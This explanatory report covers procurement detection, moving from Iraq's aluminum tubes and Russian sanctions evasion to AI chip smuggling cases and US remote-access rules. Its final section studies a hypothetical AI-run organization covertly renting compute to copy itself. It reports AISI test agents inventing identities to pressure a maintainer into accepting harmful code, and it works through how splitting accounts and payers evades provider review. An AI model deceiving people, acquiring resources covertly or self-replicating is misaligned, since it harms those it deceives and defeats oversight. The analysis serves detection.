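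The group also found facts that fit this explanation poorly. Iraq's rocket makers had earlier used tubes that fell short of the new standards. Shortly before the war, they accepted lower-quality Iraqi tubes while still trying to buy better ones abroad. The group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

### Why the specification did not settle the purpose

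All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many analysts took this as evidence that Iraq meant to use them that way. But the tubes were dual-use, so the analysts had to compare how well they fit each purpose. The tubes matched Iraq's rocket tubes in length, diameter and wall thickness. To make Zippe-type rotors, Iraqi engineers would have had to cut them to less than half their length and shave most of the metal from the walls.

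According to Albright, a CIA analyst's briefing to the IAEA in January 2003 included a table that compared the tubes with the two centrifuge designs but left out the rocket. Albright had publicly disputed the government's claims since September 2002, so he was not a neutral observer. But the commissioners, who had access to the classified files, concluded that the tubes were a precise fit for Iraq's rockets. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that a Senate committee also found that the available information pointed to rockets.

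Tight tolerances were weak evidence that Iraq wanted its tubes for centrifuges, though they had seemed to be the best evidence. In February 2003 Colin Powell asked the Security Council why Iraq would keep refining the tubes if they were for rockets that would soon blow up. The Iraqi who had set the tolerances told IAEA inspectors that he wanted more accurate rockets that wouldn't stick in the launcher, as one had done before exploding. A report from Iraq's rocket program noted that some engineers had asked for tight specifications to look effective. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* describes a prewar argument that unskilled engineers would copy a foreign rocket as exactly as they could because they didn't trust their own judgment. Tolerances can reflect the buyer's worries as much as the part's purpose. Machining the tubes into centrifuge rotors would also have undone much of the precision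 Iraq was paying for.

The price wasn't conclusive either. The October estimate treated a payment of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but a US manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a tube without the tight tolerances.

A better test was what else Iraq was buying. A plant with 25,000 centrifuges would also need 50,000 bearings, 25,000 outer casings and 50,000 end caps. Nobody detected such orders, although Iraq had made little effort to hide the tubes. *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013) recommends government watch lists that would reveal suspicious combinations of goods. Combinations can mislead too. Iraq was reportedly also trying to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, all useful for making centrifuges, but the two sources who reported the magnets said they were probably for missiles.

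### What wrong accusations cost

The commission traced the misjudgment of Iraq's nuclear program mostly to the misreading of the tubes. Identifying them correctly would have removed the main evidence for the most frightening argument for invading Iraq, but the US government had other arguments, so it is impossible to say whether a correct reading would have prevented the war.

The misreading might also have caused a confrontation with China. Cordukes said officials at the factory told him the United States was prepared to use military force to stop the shipment. If this secondhand account is true, Washington was ready to risk a clash over parts for short-range rockets.

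Kam Kiu was never paid for the tubes it shipped, worth about $30,000 at the contract price, and lost the rest of the order. The Baghdad trader fled Iraq because the government threatened him with jail unless he made up the shortfall. But both would have suffered these losses even if analysts had recognized that the tubes were for rockets, because the sale was still illegal.

Harm to innocent firms is harder to find, because a seller who turns away a legitimate trading company doesn't have to report it, and the company may never learn why. When most flagged orders are innocent, as in the earlier screening examples, a stricter rule can block many honest buyers for each extra network it catches. Albright testified that, under existing rules, probably the only way to stop trading companies from hiding the real end use was to refuse all business with them, which would also cut off the honest ones.

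### Estimating what reaches Russia

Investigators in the tubes case had a container to examine. To estimate goods that nobody stopped, researchers use three methods that measure different things. They compare trade records, look at the prices embargoed buyers pay, or examine the parts that reach the battlefield.

Mirror statistics compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. Suppose European countries report selling $100 million of machine tools to a Central Asian country, whose customs service records only $40 million arriving. The missing $60 million may have gone to Russia, but late deliveries, different customs codes or a wrongly recorded destination could also explain some of it. The comparison would also miss machines that the country recorded correctly before a dealer drove them into Russia.

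The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks Russia's imports of high-priority goods. In *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026), it compared published export statistics with records of individual import transactions and concluded that the official figures may understate Russia's imports of military-use goods. Totals based only on exporters' statistics are therefore better treated as minimums.

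*China's Support for Russia* (Deryugina and Shepotylo, 2026) reports that China supplies close to 60 percent of Russia's imports, including microelectronics, machine tools and drone components that Russia's defense industry can no longer buy in the West. That figure covers all goods, so it doesn't show how many end up in weapons. But it suggests that Western governments can already see much of the trade they fail to stop.

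The largest recent estimate of what sanctions cost Russian buyers comes from the Constitution Protection Bureau (SAB), a Latvian intelligence service. SAB reported in 2026 that, according to Russia's internal calculations, the country spent about $130 billion extra from 2022 to 2025, or $32.5 billion a year, on sanctioned goods it had previously bought more cheaply in the West. This excludes goods Russia couldn't get at all. SAB considers the figure very optimistic and thinks the real damage from sanctions is many times greater, partly because the calculations omit losses such as tax revenue. Outsiders can't check how Russian officials chose the prewar prices or allowed for inflation, and SAB works for a government that supports the sanctions.

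Even if the $130 billion estimate is right, it doesn't show how much Russia bought. If sanctioned goods cost 40 percent more than before, $32.5 billion a year in extra costs implies that Russia paid about $114 billion a year for them. If prices doubled, it implies only $65 billion. Higher prices also don't prove that fewer goods arrive, since a buyer may pay a large premium and still get everything he needs.

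Foreign parts in captured weapons show that supplies continue, and their date codes can show how recently, but not how many parts are imported. As an example with an invented production figure and price, suppose Russia builds 1,000 drones a month, each with 98 foreign parts (the minimum count from one Geran-4) at an average of $10 each. The 98,000 parts would cost less than $1 million a month, an amount that could easily be hidden by errors in national trade statistics. A program can therefore depend on imports too small for mirror statistics to detect.

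### How many operations are there?

*Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan*, by Albright, Brannan and Stricker, says that no one knows how many nuclear procurement operations exist. The Russian estimates measure the value of a broad trade rather than the number of networks, so they don't contradict this. Nuclear purchases can also be tiny by comparison. If SAB's figure is right, the whole tube order was worth about as much as Russia overpays in 15 minutes.

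Likely customers are easier to count than networks. Albright, Stricker and Wood say that roughly two dozen countries have pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the past fifty years, and that almost all of them depended heavily on foreign supplies. But this doesn't give the number of networks, because one country can run several, and Khan's network served several countries.

Two independent searches could provide an estimate of how many networks exist. Suppose customs officers find 30 networks and bank investigators find 20, with six on both lists. The bank investigators have found a fifth of the networks that customs knows about. If they have also found a fifth of all networks, there are about 100. But real lists are rarely independent. Agencies and researchers pass each other tips, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. A network careful enough to escape one search will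 probably escape the other too, which also makes the estimate too low.

Albright, Stricker and Wood also wrote in 2013 that illicit nuclear trade appeared to be getting worse because more countries could make sensitive goods, and many of those countries had weak export controls. Those are good reasons to expect more opportunities for smuggling, but without a count of networks, nobody can tell whether more were operating.

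## Does buying computing power or digital services leave traces like those of physical goods?

Iraq's aluminum tubes left a trail because a factory had to make them, a ship had to carry them, and someone in Jordan had to collect them. A buyer of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, can skip some or all of these steps. They can buy the machines, rent time on someone else's, or pay for access to a finished AI model.

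### What makes a purchase traceable

Six properties of physical goods helped investigators in the earlier cases. If a good has few makers, investigators have few companies to ask. A serial number ties one item to one sale, a link that Conflict Armament Research could rarely make for mass-produced chips. Heavy goods need a carrier and a bill of lading, and goods that cross a border need a customs declaration. A long delivery gives officials time to act, and a known place of use gives inspectors a site to visit.

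The table scores four purchases on these properties and adds a seventh, what the seller can see after the sale. The scores are rough judgments.

| Property | Centrifuge parts | AI servers | Rented compute | Paid access to an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few makers | Weak: many workshops can make the simpler parts | Strong: few companies design the chips | Weak: many providers | Weak: few leading developers, but many resellers |
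| Serial numbers | Weak: rare on small parts | Strong: on servers and chips | Weak: the provider knows the chips, but customers can switch | None: only accounts, which are easy to replace |
| Weight | Strong | Strong | None | None |
| Border crossing | Strong | Strong | None when the customer rents | None |
| Delivery time | Strong: weeks or months | Strong: days or weeks | None: minutes | None: minutes |
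| Place of use | Strong: an enrichment plant | Weak: any data center with enough power | Weak: a known data center, but a distant user | None: any internet connection |
| Seller's view after the sale | None | Weak | Strong | Strong |

Servers do best on the first six properties, so they should be the hardest of the four to smuggle. But prosecutors allege that people have smuggled them in very large numbers.

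### The server cases

An AI server is a computer that holds several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for training and running AI models. Exporters need a US license to send the most advanced ones to China or Hong Kong. At the time of the sales described below, they generally didn't need one for Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand.

On 1 October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade, a computer company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China. Prosecutors say he routed them through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, and that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024 (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged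 $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). Lui has not been tried.

One of Lui's alleged orders was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million. STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026) reports that the Malaysian buyer had supplied a form acknowledging the US restrictions, and that the packing list described the servers as controlled goods that needed a license for China. The papers apparently described the goods accurately and misstated only their destination. In March 2024 an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official by e-mail that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer based in China.

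In the second case, which involves larger sums, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker arranged for a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm allegedly repackaged servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in about three weeks in April and May 2025. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro, which is not charged in the indictment. One of the three men was a fugitive when the charges became public.

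The manufacturer's compliance staff audited the Southeast Asian company in August 2025. According to the indictment, the defendants had filled a rented warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, or non-working copies. They later staged some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that visit, a surveillance camera filmed the broker and another man as they allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moved them to the dummies and their boxes.

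A third case, Operation Gatekeeper, has led to convictions. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips and received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. Two other men face charges. Prosecutors allege that one of them had workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN".

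The fourth case concerns Janford Realtor, a Florida company that dealt in chips, although its name suggests real estate. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, reports that the company's partners allegedly received $3.89 million from Chinese accounts and exported 400 older A100 chips.

Faisal's $974 million total adds the money received in the Florida case, the value of exports and attempted exports in the Hsu case, and the value of servers allegedly diverted in the other two. Most of the total is unproven, and it leaves out the rest of the $2.5 billion in purchases, so it could overstate or understate the trade.

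### What exposed them

None of the public accounts of these four cases explains what first made investigators suspicious. In Gatekeeper, the earliest known step was in February 2025, when Commerce agents in Atlanta seized a shipment of GPU components with false shipping information, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, but something earlier may have led them to that shipment. An undercover agent later watched the relabeling in a New Jersey warehouse. The surveillance film of the dummy servers is good evidence against the men in it, but investigators are unlikely to have looked for it unless they already had doubts about the warehouse.

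The payments could have made a bank suspicious, because shipping companies normally move servers for customers, yet two of them were paying a computer dealer $176 million. A real estate company buying AI chips is a mismatch similar to BIS's example of a bakery ordering lasers. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) notes that payments in the $2.5 billion case also passed through New York banks. However, there is no public evidence that a bank report started any of the four investigations.

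A seller's questions did stop another alleged scheme. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Tommy Shad English, an American, ordered 750 servers in October 2023 for about $170 million on behalf of a Thai company, and paid more than $20 million toward them. When the seller began a compliance review, English asked it to copy two associates on the e-mails. The seller replied that one associate's company was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was included. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the Thai end user. The sale fell through, as did a second order, for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company.

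This case supports the idea that detection is easier when a product has few makers, because two companies checked the order and the second made the chips in 600 of the servers. But the defendants also made detection easy. Prosecutors quoted a message in which an associate assured the others that nobody could use their conversation as evidence.

Officials say the first lead in their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, came from data. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports a joint government statement that Commerce Department monitoring systems detected suspicious activity in 2024. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company and officials visited Megaspeed's site. The statement announced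 no charges, so the lead may still be a false positive.

### Checking where a chip is

The dummy servers passed for real ones because inspectors looked at boxes and stickers. A chip could instead identify itself electronically. Under one type of proposal, each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key that its maker had recorded. A server at a known place would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with the key and return it, which a non-working copy couldn't do.

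The time a chip takes to answer a checking server also limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer after 5 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 500 kilometers. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away, could answer that quickly, but one in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 38 milliseconds.

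The check can prove only that a chip is near, because a slow network delays the answer just as distance does. An honest data center with poor connections could therefore look like a smuggler. A chip that is switched off gives no answer, and the owner can say it is in storage. Regulators would have to require chips to report every few weeks and treat silence as a red flag, but some owners have good reasons to keep their machines off the internet. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could also fake its location, answering from Kuala Lumpur while the chip worked in Shanghai.

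The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require makers to build some form of location verification into controlled chips. Nvidia has argued publicly against putting back doors or remote shut-off switches in chips because hackers could exploit them. Location verification needs neither, but it adds software that customers have to trust. Foreign customers may not want an American company, and perhaps its government, to know where their chips are, and could buy from a competitor. The check would also miss chips already sold unless their owners installed an update, which smugglers wouldn't do.

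Electricity use is a cruder check. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 2,000 such servers would need about 20 megawatts before cooling. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company that reports importing 2,000 servers but uses only enough power for 500 should be able to show officials the other 1,500.

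### What a provider of rented compute can see

A company that rents out chips in its data center deals with the customer every day, whereas a pump manufacturer learns nothing more about its pump after shipping it. The rental company has the account holder's name and payment details, the network addresses the customer logs in from, the number of chips in use and the hours they run. It can also cut off the service immediately, while a manufacturer can't recall a pump from an enrichment plant.

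Renting therefore makes a cover story harder to maintain. A front company has to look plausible only once to buy a pump, but a supposed kitchen design firm that runs 700 chips day and night for three months has to look plausible the whole time. However, the provider can see how much computing its customers do but usually not what they are computing, because customers expect their data to be private.

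Renting computing power also requires smaller payments than buying the hardware. In the Lui case, 27 servers cost about $282,000 each. If each held eight chips, 750 chips would cost about $26 million. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 per chip per hour, using 750 chips continuously for a month would cost about $1.1 million, which is less likely to stand out in a bank's records.

Resellers can completely hide their customers from the provider. If a reseller rents 5,000 chips and divides them among 40 customers, the provider sees one large customer, and only the reseller knows who the 40 are. The distributors in Conflict Armament Research's traces were in a similar position, and many didn't answer its inquiries. A provider has more leverage than an investigator because it can require the customers' names as a condition of continued service. But it also earns money from the reseller, so it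 may prefer not to ask.

### The US rules in late 2026

For years, American export rules controlled chips but apparently not the rental of time on them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the rules because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and data centers there rented computing power to Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips themselves.

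On 13 May 2025 BIS issued three guidance documents on advanced chips, rented computing and data centers, according to Compliance Podcast Network's *Red Flags Rising* (2025). One covered the ban on taking part in a deal after a known violation. The guidance applied the existing knowledge standard to these sales but did not create a general ban on renting chips to Chinese companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, introduced a license requirement for supplying advanced chips to certain overseas data centers. It covers any that will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parents are headquartered, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote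 Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. That equals about 750 H100 chips.

The rule makes sellers ask about their customers' customers. BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data center's checks on its users, including who owns or controls them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data center can't or won't supply the information, the exporter has a red flag to resolve before shipping. The rule also covers access through an intermediary and chips already installed in a data center that later starts serving such customers. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.

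The rule also requires licenses for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a narrower exception. These license requirements may matter more than the rental rule for cases like Lui's, because his alleged shipments to Kuala Lumpur needed no license, so no licensing officer reviewed the buyers.

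A customer could still avoid the threshold by spreading its rentals across providers. BIS adds up computing power across data centers only if they share resources or workloads. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers without any provider crossing the limit, as long as the providers had no similar customers. Spreading one large training run over ten separate sites would be slow and difficult, but many smaller jobs would run well this way. A front company with a local nominee owner would also pass an ownership check, as it would under the rules on affiliates of listed companies.

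The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. BIS claims that its October 2023 rules already prohibited these arrangements, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing that Congress would have to give it this power. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the rule.

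The November rule concerns data centers abroad. In January 2024 BIS proposed a separate rule requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs, but it does not appear to have become final. Even without that specific duty, American providers may have their own reasons to identify foreign customers, such as avoiding fraud or sanctions penalties.

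### Paid access to a model

A customer who pays to use an AI model opens an account, sends requests over the internet and receives answers, without renting a chip. The account has no serial number that remains after it closes, and a blocked user can open another in minutes with a new email address and payment card.

However, the developer can record every request, which gives it evidence that neither a pump maker nor a cloud provider has. It can look for accounts opened at nearly the same time, paid for with the same cards or sending requests in the same pattern. Analysts link front companies through shared addresses in a similar way, and the weakness is the same, because a university or an honest software company may also run hundreds of similar accounts.

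Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models, in order to train their own. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, and it said the companies had gone through commercial resellers. One reseller's network allegedly ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, and outsiders can't check them.

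If the report is accurate, a developer can detect large-scale resale, though in this case only after millions of messages had gone through. The volume probably made detection easier. A reseller's customer who sends a few hundred ordinary requests a day would be much harder to distinguish from other users, and the developer would see the reseller's payment details, not the customer's.

### Is compute a chokepoint?

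A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few sellers that investigators can detect most buyers by watching them. Nvidia's position in AI chips is the best argument that computing power has one. When Commerce wanted to know what Megaspeed had bought, it could ask one company for records of both direct and indirect sales. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports that prosecutors have also sought Nvidia's help as a witness in the Supermicro case. Investigators of Khan's network had no comparable company to ask, since the network's parts came from workshops in several countries.

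The smuggling cases show the limits of this advantage. Nvidia knows which server makers buy its chips, but the servers then pass through distributors, and in the $510 million case an executive of the server maker allegedly helped hide the buyers. Faisal reports that another manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced servers found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer but said it didn't know how the servers had reached Shanghai. Records like these can help investigators find the first buyer after a diversion, but they don't prevent the diversion.

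Relying on one seller also makes that seller's judgment very important. Congress is questioning Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang about his admitted relationship with Megaspeed's founder. He says Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. The government can also relax the control. On the day prosecutors announced Hsu's guilty plea, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, one of the two chip models Hsu had smuggled.

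The chokepoint is probably still useful despite smuggling. The Thai orders failed, and smugglers have to pay for brokers, warehouses and false papers. But BIS has few people to watch a very valuable trade. CyberScoop cites Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who says smuggling of the newest chips is widespread and a single shipment can cost more than BIS's yearly enforcement budget.

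Older chips weaken the argument in another way. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, and people were allegedly still smuggling it years later, so it evidently remained useful. A buyer can also use more chips that each fall below the licensing thresholds, like the buyer who orders three small pumps instead of one large one. This takes more electricity and engineering, and it works better for running a model than for training a leading one. Many owners also sell used chips, and the maker may have no record of those sales.

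Monitoring Nvidia's sales shows which data centers have its chips, but not who is using them at a given time. Finding that out would require customer checks at every provider of rented compute, including small ones with few compliance staff.

A user of an open-weight model may not need to buy anything from its developer. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone can download them. The developer then sees no account, payment or requests. The user still needs chips to run the model, but a few servers may be enough, and they could be old, second-hand or rented under another name. Monitoring compute sellers is therefore much more useful against someone who needs thousands of the newest chips than against someone who needs a few dozen.

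## Which of these techniques would reveal an AI-run organization buying through intermediaries?

In all the cases so far, people decided what to buy, even when they were buying access to AI. In an AI-run organization, AI systems in practice make the decisions, including what to buy, whoever signs for them. Such an organization would be buying covertly if people or companies signed and paid on its behalf and it hid what the purchases were for. No confirmed example seems to be public, so the organization described here is hypothetical.

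Suppose AI systems run an online bookkeeping company whose director signs whatever they send him. The company spends most of its income on rented computing power. It tells the provider that the computing power is for bookkeeping, but the systems use most of it to run more copies of themselves. Several other companies, each with its own director, rent more on the same pretext. The copies might be working for a human owner who wants to hide what he is doing, or toward a goal that no person chose. The provider would see the same contracts and payments either way.

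If a human network used AI software to write a broker's e-mails, the broker might be more convincing, but investigators would still be looking for a procurement office with people in it.

### What AI systems have done so far

The nearest real examples of AI-run organizations are small businesses that operate openly. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems, opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive, choosing the products and setting the prices. Fortune (2026) reports that each of the lab's businesses has a lead agent, with other agents under it for tasks such as procurement.

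The lab's founders signed the shop's lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that the lab gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, and formally employs the shop's workers. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, lab staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. An ordinary company can therefore already let an AI make decisions while people sign the documents.

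The results have been poor. After five months the shop had about $60,000 left and had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The lab had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labor law. Barmann sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing the startup, in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026). If so, the lab has a reason to exaggerate Luna's independence, which makes the interventions it admits to more credible than its claims of autonomy.

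These trials tested whether an agent could make a shop profitable. A skeptic could fairly conclude from them that an AI-run organization would go broke before anyone needed to detect it, unless it had stolen money or a rich backer and so didn't have to make a profit.

The best evidence that AI agents can deceive outsiders comes from the August 2026 *Incident Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The report covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code, but he refused.

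AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. The institute isn't certain that the agents knew they were dealing with real people, and it sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. None of the main incidents it describes involved a purchase. But a covert buyer also needs identities to open accounts, and some of the agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Li Fangwei's network saved effort in the same way, and reusing accounts would let an investigator connect one agent to the next.

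AISI also tests whether models could copy themselves from one computer to another, which requires obtaining compute without help, among other skills. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates in these tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the tasks as simplified. AISI thought the models would probably fail in real conditions, partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to new computing resources, and it had no evidence that any had tried to copy themselves spontaneously. The latest results are from 2025, and newer models are probably better. Still, a provider of rented compute could check its customers at the step where the models had trouble.

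### Technique by technique

Bank reports and customer checks by compute providers would probably work best against an AI-run organization. Searches that start from known entities and physical surveillance would work worst, at least at first.

| Technique | Trace it uses | What it assumes about the buyer | Does that hold here? | What someone would have to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flags | An order that doesn't fit the customer | Its cover story has gaps | Partly: AI can answer technical questions well, but the business must still look real | Checks that continue after the sale and question the person who signs |
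| Searches from known entities | Shared suppliers, addresses and directors | Someone has already identified part of the network | No | A register of confirmed incidents, with account and company names |
| Component tracing | Markings on recovered parts | Investigators can recover something it bought | Only for chips it owns | Records that link accounts to payers, through every reseller |
| Physical surveillance | Ships, buildings and deliveries | It has a site and receives goods | Rarely: it can rent space on machines that others also use | Inspections and usage reports for data centers |
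| Bank reports | Payments that don't fit the payer | It pays through banks | Mostly | A key term for this kind of case, and totals for linked payers |
| Agency pooling | Partial records that share a name | Agencies hold the records and may share them | Partly: private providers hold most of them | A legal basis for sharing, and a body to receive the records |
| Informants | Someone who knows the real buyer | Insiders know enough to tell | Partly: the people who sign may know very little | A reporting route that covers lawful but suspicious cases |

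BIS's advice about customers who don't understand a product is less useful here, because an AI system can discuss chips by e-mail more fluently than most brokers can discuss pumps. A seller learns more by calling the director. When a job applicant remarked that Luna's camera was off, the agent replied that it was an AI and had no face. An organization with something to hide would put its human director on the call instead, and he might be unable to say why a bookkeeping company needs 1,000 chips. Many honest directors couldn't explain it either, but they could bring in an engineer who can.

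Evidence that an AI system placed the order is a much weaker red flag, because legitimate businesses may also order this way. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how an agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. A wholesaler that refused such customers would lose honest business.

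Component tracing has a closer digital equivalent than the table suggests. If an agent causes harm, investigators may recover an account name, a message or a piece of code. They can then ask the service that hosted it who opened the account, and the payment company who paid. As with Conflict Armament Research's traces, the trail can end at a reseller that doesn't know its customer or won't answer.

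### No list, no distinctive good and often no crime

C4ADS could begin its search in Pakistan with 55 companies because governments had spent years identifying procurers. No comparable list exists for covert AI-run organizations. Starting from openly AI-run businesses wouldn't help much. Luna's shop, one such business, gets many of its products from Amazon, according to an employee, and sharing a supplier that almost everyone uses isn't evidence of a connection.

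Investigators might get the first names to search for from accidents at AI companies. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants companies to log incidents of agents misbehaving and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. If those logs included account names and payment details, cloud providers could search for them among their own customers. But responding to an incident can destroy such evidence. After AISI's agents created accounts on GitHub, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what they had left there. This protected other users, but an outside investigator could search for the traces only if somebody had kept a copy.

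The second difference is in what the organizations buy. An enrichment plant needs maraging steel and large vacuum pumps, which few other customers want. The bookkeeping organization needs computing power, e-mail accounts and payment services, as any software company does. Analysts could compare the dimensions of Iraq's aluminum tubes with those of rocket and centrifuge parts, but rented computing time has no dimensions they could check this way.

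The quantity a company buys is still informative. A bookkeeping firm with 300 clients shouldn't need 1,000 chips, although a small firm that trains its own models might. The combination of purchases may be more revealing. Growing companies often rent more computing power, but few set up a new company under a new director each time.

The third difference is legal. Iraq's tube order was illegal whatever the tubes were for, but no general rule seems to stop a company from letting AI systems choose what it buys. Andon Labs does so openly. The US rule on remote access to chips wouldn't cover an American bookkeeping company with no foreign parent, even if an AI made its decisions.

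This matters because much of the detection system depends on someone suspecting an offense. Without that suspicion, a prosecutor has little basis for a subpoena, a bank has less reason to file a report, and a provider that hands over customer records may break its own privacy promises.

However, hiding a buyer usually requires lying, which is sometimes a crime. The bookkeeping company might lie to its bank about who controls it, or open accounts in the names of invented people. Prosecutors charged Li over his use of US banks, and they could take the same approach to an AI-run organization. Such an organization might also break the law by accident. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a trial in which AI agents ran a small shop in the company's offices, two agents were ready to agree on a price for onions months in advance. An employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

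Governments could require anyone who rents a large amount of computing power to name a person who controls its use. Giving a false name would then be an offense that investigators could pursue. The burden would fall mainly on honest customers, and the organization could name its director, who would sign the form along with its other documents. The rule would still help, because he would be personally liable for a false statement and might ask more questions.

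### Two hundred accounts under the limit

In an example with invented figures, a cloud provider without a list of suspects reviews any account that spends more than $10,000 a month. The bookkeeping organization opens 200 accounts and spends $9,000 a month on each, so the provider reviews none of them, although together they spend $1.8 million a month. At a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour, that buys 900,000 chip-hours, enough to run 1,250 chips nonstop for 30 days. Each account uses only about six of those chips.

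The organization's total purchases show up only when someone groups the accounts by payer, and how much of the total shows up depends on how the organization has divided its payments.

| Arrangement | Largest monthly total a provider sees for one payer | Who could see more |
|---|---|---|
| One provider, one payer | $1.8 million | Nobody: this is the full amount |
| Ten providers, one payer with 20 accounts at each | $180,000 | The payer's bank, which sees $1.8 million |
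| One provider, ten payers with 20 accounts each | $180,000 | An analyst who can link the ten payers |
| One provider, 200 payers with one account each | $9,000 | An analyst who can link the 200 payers |

In the first three arrangements, the provider would only have to apply its $10,000 limit to payers instead of accounts. The fourth arrangement defeats that check, and the organization could afford it. If each paying company costs $2,000 a year to set up and maintain, 200 of them cost $400,000, less than 2 percent of the $21.6 million the organization spends on computing each year.

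Finding people to direct the companies would be harder. Two hundred companies with separate directors would mean 200 people who might talk to a bank or the police, while a search of the company registry would show if one professional director served them all. A bank that looks one payment further back may also find that the companies' money all comes from the same place.

Grouping by payer also catches honest customers. Suppose the provider has 50,000 payers, and 400 of them each spend a total of more than $1 million a month. Grouping narrows the search to those 400, but only one is the bookkeeping organization, which pays from a single company. Most of the others are universities, software companies and resellers.

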